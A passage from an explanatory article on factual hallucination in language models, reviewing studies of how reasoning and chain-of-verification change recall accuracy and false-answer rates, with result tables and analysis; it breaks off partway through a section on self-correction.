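On EntityQuestions, 29% of answers were not correct after only true facts, compared with 68% after at least one false fact. These figures exaggerate the harm that false facts do, because a model that knows little about a subject will both invent more facts and miss more answers. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared texts about the same question, using only questions with at least ten texts of each kind. They plotted the share of right answers after a false fact against the share after only true facts. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which suggest a real effect, but a much smaller one than the table suggests. Part of this effect may be noise,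 since random error in the plot's horizontal values also pulls the slope below 1.

They also calculated the expected accuracy of a system that kept only the better reasoning texts. On SimpleQA Verified, keeping those that stated any facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those with no false facts raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. These gains are modest for the work involved, and the method used web search to check the facts. A system with web search could often look up the answer directly, so the result is more useful for guiding model training than for answering questions.

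Reasoning also turns some right answers wrong, which average gains hide. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers with and without reasoning to each TriviaQA question, using five sizes of Qwen3. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning corrected 11.7% of all answers and made 7.5% wrong, so accuracy rose only from 52.2% to 56.4%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the largest, it corrected 10.2% and made 6.3% wrong. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer differently on two runs in the same mode. But where a right answer had become wrong, the written reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused", which suggests that the reasoning itself led to the error.

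### Stored facts and missing ones

If reasoning works by improving recall, it should help with facts the model has stored and do little for the rest. Calderon and colleagues could test this because they had measured storage separately. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the model had stored but could not recall directly. It led to correct answers for at most about 20% of the facts the model had not stored, and some of those were probably good guesses or facts that the storage test had missed.

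Reasoning improved recall most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on stored facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 11 points on stored facts from popular pages. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions (such as which band first played at the Boardwalk) and 12 on direct ones. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

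Chain-of-thought prompting had a smaller effect. The Gemma 3 models are not reasoning models, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. The share of facts that a Gemma 3 model had stored but couldn't recall peaked at 40% when the model answered directly and at 33% when it was prompted to reason.

This helps explain why Sprague and colleagues saw so little benefit from chain-of-thought on knowledge questions. Many of their question sets were multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise the right answer. Calderon and colleagues found that recognising the answer was easier than recalling it on reverse questions. Chain-of-thought may therefore look less useful on a multiple-choice exam than on open questions such as those in TriviaQA.

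Reasoning models also have room to improve at this kind of recall. Their developers train them mostly on maths and code, where a program can check the answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Melody Ma and John Hewitt tested whether these models reason about facts as well as they can. They added "Think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models and also forced the three open ones to leave their reasoning empty. A separate model extracted the final answer from each reply before scoring, so wordy replies lost no points.

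| Right answers | TriviaQA: empty, normal, with cue | Natural Questions: empty, normal, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8%, 12.7%, 12.8% | 6.8%, 7.4%, 7.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4%, 55.1%, 56.1% | 23.1%, 28.0%, 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2%, 60.1%, 61.2% | 24.6%, 30.7%, 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested, 90.8%, 91.5% | not tested, 57.0%, 58.1% |

On average, empty reasoning lowered scores by 6.9 points and the cue raised them by 0.8. The smallest model gained almost nothing from reasoning, perhaps because it had stored few of the facts. The gain from the cue is small but appears in every row, while on maths problems the same cue slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models already reason well about maths by default but not about facts. When chain-of-thought is used as a baseline, the classic instruction therefore adds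 little to a model that reasons anyway.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, with a full reward for an exact match, half for a reply containing the answer and none for anything else. The share of right answers rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Exact match on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, largely because the model learned to give short answers. On SimpleQA, the share of right answers rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. A model of this size probably hasn't stored most of those facts.

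The training didn't make the reasoning look any better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" at once. Reasoning texts grew only slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens on average. This fits the finding that even "Let me think." can help, since any text that happens to bring up the answer helps recall, even if a human reader would see no argument in it.

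Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, proved a limit on what reasoning can achieve when the model has not stored the fact. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and R the final reply. The mutual information I(A; M) measures how much the model's parameters reveal about the answer. Without outside sources, everything the model writes depends on A only through M, so

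I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

If m possible answers are equally likely, a standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

chance of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, I(A; M) is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time. It holds for any number of prompts sent to the same model, including majority votes over many attempts and chain-of-verification without a search system.

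Longer reasoning can make a model's answers more accurate when it has a search system. Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave GPT-5 mini difficult research questions and let it reason for longer. When it could search, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% and false answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy stayed the same and false answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

### More right answers and more false ones

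Reasoning can change how often a model answers and how often those answers are right. Let a be the share of questions it attempts and q the share of those attempts that are right. The model then answers a × q of all questions correctly and a × (1 − q) incorrectly. If a rises and q stays about the same, both shares rise.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng compared how models answered 800 SimpleQA questions with reasoning and with little or none. They told most models to answer only when sure, but left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which would otherwise have declined more than 80% of the questions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with a small amount. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

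| Model | Correct | False | Declined | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 5% → 10% |

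With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its right answers but also gave many more false ones, because it attempted far more questions at about the same success rate. This would look like a clear success if only accuracy were reported. Qwen3-8B got no more questions right but declined to answer two thirds of the questions, so reasoning would look very effective if only false answers were reported. GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer false ones.

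Longer reasoning brought less benefit than this first step. Across 14 models, Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that further reasoning seldom improved accuracy much and often added false answers. On SimpleQA, the rate of false answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B as their reasoning became more than eight times longer. GPT-OSS-20B had declined to answer 95% of the newly false questions at the lower setting. In one example, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while it made up supporting details, much like the snowballing seen in ChatGPT. A few models gave fewer false answers with more reasoning. Grok-3 mini did so mainly because it declined more often.

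Rewards in training may encourage models to guess. Ma and Hewitt, for instance, gave no reward for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for wrong answers. Ma and Hewitt counted only right answers, so it is unclear whether their trained model also gave more wrong ones.

The best-known case of accuracy and hallucination rate rising together is in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report published with the models in April 2025. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the older reasoning model o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%. The figures were 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. If both are shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of them and was right on about 75% of its attempts, while o3 attempted 92% and was right on about 64%. OpenAI wrote that o3 makes more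 claims overall, both true and false, and that it didn't yet know why.

Since o1 is itself a reasoning model, reasoning alone can't account for o3's false claims. Results for OpenAI's next models support this. The GPT-5 system card (August 2025) reports the share of false claims in long answers to FActScore prompts without web access. It was 24.2% for o3 and 37.7% for o4-mini, but only 3.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 5.6% for GPT-4o, which does not reason. On real ChatGPT conversations with web access, OpenAI found that the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for GPT-5 with reasoning, while the number of correct claims per response dropped only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2. Whether reasoning models have higher or lower error rates than others can therefore depend on which models are compared. In *PhantomBench* (2026), for example, the reasoning models had higher hallucination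 rates than the others, yet GPT-OSS-20B had a lower rate at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

Newer models show the same trade-off. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score is slightly lower. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, reported that in June Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on the Omniscience benchmark but 15th for avoiding false answers.

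The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a model that never declines to answer has a rate of 100% however much it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. For a model that gets 60% of questions right, the same fall would cut false answers from about 37% of all questions to about 20% without the model recalling any more facts.

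## Chain-of-verification: checking a draft with separate questions

A language model can often identify its own false statement when asked about it separately, as ChatGPT did in Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiments. Chain-of-verification makes this kind of check part of the process of answering.

The method comes from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023). The version published in 2024 keeps the main results and adds comparisons with other methods. Most of the tests used Llama 65B, the largest model in the LLaMA family. Meta had not trained it to follow instructions, so each prompt began with three worked examples.

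### The four steps

In the paper's running example, ChatGPT is asked to name some politicians who were born in New York and answers incorrectly. The prompts below adapt the templates that Dhuliawala and colleagues printed for another task, writing biographies.

| Step | What the prompt contains after the worked examples | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York. | Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others |
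| 2. Plan | The question and the draft | Where was Hillary Clinton born? Then the same question about Trump, Bloomberg and everyone else on the list |
| 3. Answer | The verification questions | Chicago; Queens, New York City; Boston; and so on |
| 4. Revise | The draft, the words "From another source", and the verification questions with their answers | Donald Trump, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and others |

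The templates use worked examples to show the model what to do and contain no instruction to look for mistakes. The examples for the second step pair facts from a passage with questions that test them. Those for the third step are ordinary questions with answers. Each example for the last step gives a passage, some checks and a corrected passage that agrees with the checks. The phrase "From another source" presents the model's own answers as outside evidence, although the method uses no search system.

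The method depends on the verification questions being easier than the original one. On a set of list questions like the one about New York, about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. One likely reason is that the original question goes from a city to the people born there, while the check goes from a person to a birthplace. Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference between direct and reverse questions in much newer models.

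### What each prompt can see

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four variants, which differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers a verification question.

| Variant | Visible when answering a verification question | How the model revises the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft and the earlier questions and answers | From the draft and all the checks |
| Two-step | The list of questions and the earlier answers, but not the draft | From the draft and all the checks |
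| Factored | That question alone | From the draft and all the checks |
| Factor+revise | That question alone | Compares each fact with its check in a separate prompt, then rewrites |

In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers them in one prompt. In the two-step variant, it answers them in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored variant also leaves out the draft, but uses a separate prompt for each question so that the answers cannot influence one another. Factor+revise adds a step in which the model compares each original fact with the answer to its verification question and labels the fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

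Hiding the draft matters because a model's answer depends on everything in its prompt. The joint variant answers each verification question with the draft in the prompt, and the factored variant answers it without the draft. If the draft wrongly lists Hillary Clinton among people born in New York, the model becomes more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. For illustration, if it gave that answer 10% of the time without the draft and 50% of the time with it, the joint variant would miss the error five times as often as the factored variant.

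Later experiments support this explanation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models chose a wrong option, it was one of those earlier mistakes more than 75% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so by chance this would happen a third of the time if the conversation contained one mistake, and more often if it contained several. The experimenters picked the mistakes at random, so the models were not just repeating errors they would have made anyway.

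Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of earlier errors from that of a long prompt. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the models' earlier replies to contain a chosen share of errors. They then scored each new step on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. This also happened with larger models, but reasoning models largely avoided it. Hiding the draft may therefore matter less for reasoning models than it did for Llama 65B, though adding numbers is a different task from recalling facts.

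### Lists of names

The first two tests used questions whose answers are lists. Dhuliawala and colleagues built 56 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, each asking for people of some profession born in some city. The database held about 600 correct names for a typical question. A harder set had 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films or orchids endemic to Vietnam, with about eight correct answers each. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong items per answer and the published precision.

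| Llama 65B | Wikidata: correct, wrong | Wikidata: precision | Categories: correct, wrong | Categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, no checking | 0.59, 2.95 | 0.17 | 0.55, 4.05 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.41, 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.30, 1.69 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.38, 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.38, 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.52, 1.52 | 0.22 |

On the Wikidata questions, the two-step variant raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36. Over the whole set, it cut the number of wrong names from about 165 to 38 and correct names from about 33 to 21. More than a third of the correct names were therefore lost, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small. The final answers averaged 0.38 correct names each, so at least 62% of them must have contained none.

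Part of the method's effect is to make answers shorter, but shortening a list does not by itself raise precision. Let P be the precision of the draft, k the share of its correct names that survive the check, and w the share of its wrong names that survive. Then

precision after checking = P × k / (P × k + (1 − P) × w)

If the model deleted names at random, k and w would be equal and precision would stay at P. The two-step variant kept 64% of the correct names and 23% of the wrong ones, so the checks helped the model distinguish correct names from wrong ones. Both percentages are net figures, because a revision can also add names.

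Errors in the checks also explain why correct names disappear. If the model gives the wrong birthplace for someone who was born in the right city, it deletes a correct name. The model answered 70% of verification questions correctly, so one would expect it to lose about 30% of the correct names. The three variants lost between 31% and 36%.

The two-step and factored variants both did better than the joint one, as expected if seeing the draft leads the model to repeat its errors. There is too little data to say which of the two is better. On Wikidata, they differ by about six wrong names in total.

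The published precision figures for the category lists do not match the published item counts. The two-step variant's reported averages of 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong items give a precision of 0.49, but the reported precision is 0.21. The factored variant's counts give 0.25 rather than the reported 0.22. The 0.52 may be a misprint, because a precision of 0.21 with 0.50 correct items would require about 1.9 wrong ones. Precision rose from the original 0.12 whichever figure is correct, but the number of wrong items that the two-step variant removed is uncertain.

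### Questions with a fixed set of answers

The third test used 418 questions from MultiSpanQA, a subset of Natural Questions in which each question has several short answers. For example, the accepted answers to "Who invented the first printing press and in what year?" are Johannes Gutenberg and 1450. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the model no documents, so it had to answer from what it had learned in training.

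| Llama 65B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, no checking | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Joint | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Factored | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Recall rose along with precision, so the method must have added correct answers as well as removing wrong ones. The results probably differed from those on the list tasks because of the form of the questions. Asking where Hillary Clinton was born can show that she doesn't belong on a list of New Yorkers, but it doesn't name someone who does. Asking when Gutenberg invented the printing press can produce the right year to replace a wrong one. MultiSpanQA is therefore the paper's best evidence that chain-of-verification can recover facts that the model had stored but failed to retrieve in its first answer.

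### Biographies

In the fourth test, the model wrote short biographies of people from the *FActScore* benchmark. To keep the prompts short enough for Llama 65B, Dhuliawala and colleagues had the model go through its draft one sentence at a time and write a question to check each fact. They scored the results with FActScore's automatic evaluator, which uses a small language model and Wikipedia passages to check each fact.

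Multiplying the average score by the average number of facts gives an estimate of how many facts Wikipedia supports in an average biography. The estimate is rough because longer biographies may be more or less accurate than shorter ones.

| Model and method | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported (estimate) | Unsupported (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, few-shot | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
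| Llama 65B, joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama 65B, factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 65B, factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 58.7% | 34.7 | 20.4 | 14.3 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about half a supported fact per biography. This is a much better tradeoff than on the Wikidata lists, which lost more than a third of their correct names. The explicit comparison seems important, since the factored variant, which lacks it, kept fewer supported facts and more unsupported ones. A model that has to find contradictions and rewrite the text in the same step may miss some contradictions and drop correct facts.

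Even factor+revise can delete too much. In the paper's example, the question is what mainly caused the Mexican–American War. The draft says that the US annexed Texas in 1845 and that Mexico still considered Texas its own despite the territory's "de facto secession in the 1835 Texas Revolution". When the model answers a verification question about when Texas seceded, it gives 1836. The final version leaves out the whole clause, including Mexico's claim to Texas, which helps explain why the annexation led to war. The draft was hardly wrong, since the revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence the next year.

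Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the method raised Llama 65B's score above ChatGPT's, but they took ChatGPT's score from the *FActScore* paper and did not run chain-of-verification on ChatGPT in this test. ChatGPT had no example biographies to show how long the text should be, and it produced about twice as many supported facts as Llama 65B did after checking. It also declined to write roughly 14% of the biographies, which FActScore leaves out of the average. The comparison is therefore between short, checked biographies from Llama 65B and long, unchecked ones from ChatGPT, so it doesn't show which model knows more or how the method would affect ChatGPT's score.

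Length could affect this comparison because facts later in a biography tend to be less accurate, as *FActScore* found for all the systems it graded by hand. To test this, Dhuliawala and colleagues cut the biographies by Llama 2 70B Chat, a later Meta model, to ten sentences, which raised its score only from 41.3% to 42.7%. But ChatGPT's sentences contained about 4.4 facts each, and at that rate ten sentences would hold more than 40 facts, over three times as many as a checked biography by Llama 65B. The test therefore doesn't rule out a larger advantage for very short texts.

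The paper also reports that Llama 65B with factor+revise did better than PerplexityAI, a search engine that writes its answers with a language model. The automatic evaluator gave Llama 65B 71.4% and PerplexityAI 61.6%, but human annotators had given the same PerplexityAI biographies 71.5%. The evaluator may have scored Llama 65B's biographies too low as well, so these figures don't establish which system is more accurate. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that PerplexityAI was still ahead on the rarest subjects, where looking things up matters most.

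The 2024 version also compares chain-of-verification with other ways of correcting biographies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. One of these, SelfCheckGPT, samples several texts on the same subject and flags sentences in the draft that those texts don't support. Another, ChatProtect, looks for statements that contradict each other and rewrites them.

| Method applied to GPT-3 | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported (estimate) |
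|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, no checking | 45.3% | 15.6 | 7.1 |
| ChatProtect | 48.5% | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, two versions | 60.6% and 61.7% | 6.0 and 6.3 | 3.6 and 3.9 |
| Chain-of-verification, factor+revise | 68.6% | 9.0 | 6.2 |

Chain-of-verification had the highest score in the table and kept more supported facts than SelfCheckGPT. A stricter setting of SelfCheckGPT, not included in the table, scored higher, at 76.5%, but left only three facts per biography. The chain-of-verification result used both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model, so some of the gain may come from the second model rather than from GPT-3 checking its own work.

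### How to word a verification question

A verification question can be open-ended ("Where was Hillary Clinton born?") or yes/no ("Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?"). Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the two types on the category lists. They also tried a fixed template for checking whether each item answered the original question, so the model didn't have to write its own questions.

| Verification questions | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
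|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from a template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes-or-no questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did better than yes-or-no questions in the factored variant, but made no difference in the joint one. This fits the explanation about hiding the draft, because a yes-or-no question repeats the claim it is meant to test and so brings part of the draft back into the prompt. In the joint variant the draft is already in the prompt, so the form of the question matters less. The model's own questions also did better than the template questions, perhaps because they could address a specific property of each item.

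These differences are small for a set of 55 questions. The factored variant found only about 29 correct items, so the increase from 0.19 to 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The advantage of factored over joint checking is more convincing because it appears in every row and on other tasks.

Screenshots of ChatGPT in the 2023 version show the problem with yes-or-no questions. When asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957, but when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. When asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, it answered Washington. When asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes and, in the same reply, named the Washington hospital where he was born.

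Other screenshots show ChatGPT listing Clinton and Bloomberg as politicians born in New York, then giving their correct birthplaces in reply to separate questions. These few chosen examples suggest that the method could work on ChatGPT, but the paper doesn't measure how often going through all four steps improves ChatGPT's answers.

### The claim about chain-of-thought

Dhuliawala and colleagues also reported that chain-of-thought does not reduce hallucinations. In the 2023 version of their paper, they concluded that it "seems less appropriate" for this problem than for reasoning tasks. In the 2024 version, they dropped that sentence and limited the finding in the text to zero-shot chain-of-thought, but kept the general claim in the heading.

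The evidence comes from Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta trained to follow instructions. Dhuliawala and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the model's zero-shot prompts.

| Llama 2 70B Chat | Vanilla | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists: correct and wrong names | 0.55 and 3.93 | 0.75 and 8.92 |
| Category lists: correct and wrong items | 0.35 and 6.85 | 0.30 and 11.1 |
| MultiSpanQA: precision, recall, F1 | 0.13, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.11, 0.37, 0.17 |
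| Biographies: FActScore and number of facts | 41.3% and 64.9 | 41.1% and 49.0 |

The instruction didn't help this model on these tasks. This is consistent with ChatGPT, whose long answers contained only slightly fewer false statements with the same instruction. There is also little reason to expect a benefit, because listing people born in a city mainly requires recall, and a biography has no final answer that depends on earlier steps.

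Dhuliawala and colleagues tested chain-of-verification and chain-of-thought on different models, so their results don't show that chain-of-verification is better. They ran chain-of-verification on Llama 65B with worked examples, and chain-of-thought on Llama 2 70B Chat without any. On MultiSpanQA, the factored variant of chain-of-verification had an F1 of 0.48 and chain-of-thought had 0.17, a gap of 0.31. But without either method, Llama 65B already scored 0.39 and Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0.20, so most of the gap comes from the different models and prompts. Chain-of-verification raised its model's score by 0.09, while chain-of-thought lowered its model's score by 0.03.

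Much of that starting difference may reflect format rather than knowledge. On MultiSpanQA, Llama 2 70B Chat had slightly higher recall than Llama 65B without checking (0.40 against 0.38), but its precision was only 0.13. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that the chat model added a lot of unnecessary text, so they told it to list only the answers and used a program that recognises names to extract them from its replies. Such a program can't reliably tell a proposed answer from a name the model mentions in its reasoning, which may explain part of the rise in wrong names under chain-of-thought. Some MultiSpanQA answers are not names, so the program could also miss correct answers. Llama 65B had an advantage here because its worked examples showed what form the answer should take.

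For the biographies, the conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Chain-of-thought left the FActScore almost unchanged but shortened the text. By the same rough estimate as before, unsupported facts fell from 38 to 29 per biography, a larger absolute drop than with chain-of-verification, but supported facts also fell, from 27 to 20. The model wrote less without becoming more accurate, so the share of supported facts is more informative here than the number of unsupported ones.

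A fair test would give Llama 65B worked examples with reasoning, using the same questions and answer format as chain-of-verification. It would also need a baseline with examples of shortened answers but no verification questions, since the examples of revised drafts may teach the model to delete items. Comparing the variants partly addresses this second problem, because all of them include examples of revised answers, yet those that hide the draft do better than the joint variant.

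### Tests on newer models

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on the same models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used about 100 questions from each of several sets. HotpotQA has questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K has school maths problems. The table shows average accuracy across the models.

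| Question set | Vanilla | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA | 18.6% | 16.5% | 37.4% |

On the first three sets, the two methods differ by half a point or less, far too little to rank them with so few questions. Both improved results on HotpotQA by about two and a half points and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The large advantage that the original paper seemed to show for chain-of-verification disappears when both methods are run on the same set of models, although Tie and colleagues tested short answers rather than lists or biographies.

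GPQA is the exception, with chain-of-verification roughly doubling accuracy. But the vanilla score of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Models as capable as GPT-4o should do much better, so many of the vanilla answers may have been in a format the scorer couldn't read. If so, the extra steps may have helped mainly by making the models state a clear final choice.

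Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested chain-of-verification on facts that are much harder to recall. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B for molecular formulas, the symmetry groups of crystals and the energies involved in forming compounds. Without outside tools, each model drafted an answer, wrote verification questions, answered them independently and revised the draft. The researchers ran each question three times and measured what share of the answers that gave a value were wrong.

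| Type of fact | Wrong, vanilla | Wrong, chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal symmetry group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The method made little difference to any of the three. The figures for formation energy include a correction because about a quarter of the chain-of-verification answers used a typographic minus sign that the scoring program misread, which made them look worse than they were.

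With vanilla prompting, the models made no errors on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recent ones. If a model has never stored the formula of a new drug, asking for it again in a separate prompt will usually produce another guess. When Polat and colleagues instead checked the formulas against a chemical database and gave the models the correct value for each error, the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%.

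## When a model can check its own answers

Llama 65B got 17% of the names in its lists right, but correctly answered 70% of separate questions about them. Chain-of-verification exploits this gap. How much a model gains also depends on how good the draft was and on whether the checks get the same facts wrong.

### What a check has to achieve

Let p be the share of correct items in a draft, s the share of correct items that survive the check, and t the share of wrong items that the check removes. Then ps correct items and (1 − p)(1 − t) wrong ones remain for each item in the draft, so

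correct items per wrong item = p / (1 − p) × s / (1 − t)

If a check keeps a share s of the correct items and removes a share t of the wrong ones, it multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong items by s / (1 − t). For the two-step variant on the Wikidata lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues' published item counts give s ≈ 0.64 and t ≈ 0.77, so the factor is about 2.8. Precision rises only if the factor is above 1, which means s + t is greater than 1. A check that deletes items at random has s + t = 1, however many it deletes.

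The same check helps much less when most of the draft is already correct. In a list of 100 names with 17 correct, it would remove about 6 correct names and 64 wrong ones. If 80 were correct, it would remove about 29 correct names and 15 wrong ones. Precision would still rise, from 80% to 92%, but most readers would probably prefer the unchecked list. A stronger model therefore needs a more reliable check, particularly one that seldom rejects correct items.

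### Checks that repeat the mistake

A model can catch an error in its draft even when it answers the checking question incorrectly. Suppose a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Michael Bloomberg, who was born in Boston. If the model answers "Chicago" when asked for his birthplace, the answer is wrong but still gives it a reason to delete him. He stays on the list only if the model answers "New York".

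If errors in the checks were independent of errors in the draft, very few wrong names would survive. Suppose 30% of checks give a wrong city, and a tenth of those wrong answers happen to name the city in the original question. The model would then keep 70% of the correct names and only 3% of the wrong ones. The table shows the results for a draft with 17% precision if the model also repeats the draft's mistake for some of the wrong names.

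| Wrong names for which the check repeats the mistake | Wrong names removed | Precision after checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 83% |
| 20% | 78% | 39% |
| 50% | 49% | 22% |
| All | 0% | 13% |

In the last row, checking makes the list worse than the draft because the model still deletes some correct names but no longer deletes any wrong ones.

Llama 65B's actual precision with the two-step variant was 36%, close to the second row. This suggests that its checks often repeated the draft's mistakes, but there are other possible explanations. The model may have failed to apply some of its checks when it revised the list, or added new wrong names. Wikidata is also incomplete, so some of the names counted as wrong may have been correct.

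The model probably repeats some mistakes because it can see its draft. Llama 65B removed 67% of the wrong Wikidata names in the joint variant and 77% in the two-step variant, which hides the draft. Hiding the draft did not help it recognise correct names, as it kept 69% of them in the joint variant and 64% in the two-step variant.

Hiding the draft from the model doesn't help if the mistake is in its parameters, as it probably was for many of the molecular formulas Polat and colleagues asked for.

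Chain-of-verification barely changed ChatGPT's scores on two question sets in *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024). TruthfulQA asks about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A small OpenAI model, fine-tuned for the purpose, classified 47.9% of ChatGPT's answers as truthful without the method and 48.0% with it. The method did change the answers, since one measure of their word overlap with the reference answers rose and another fell. On 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, accuracy was 61.4% with or without the method.

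Both sets are difficult for this kind of check. If a model has learned a popular myth from its training text, it is likely to repeat the myth when it answers a verification question. A yes-or-no answer contains no list of separate claims, so the model has to work out which facts the answer depends on before it can check them. The result is consistent with the gains that Dhuliawala and colleagues found on lists and biographies, but it shows that those gains don't carry over to every factual question.

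### The dispute over self-correction

A few weeks after the first version of the chain-of-verification paper, Huang, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models can't correct their own reasoning without outside help. They had a model answer a question, review its answer and answer again, then repeated the review once. They compared the results with a method from earlier papers, which stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one.

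| Accuracy | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| ChatGPT, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
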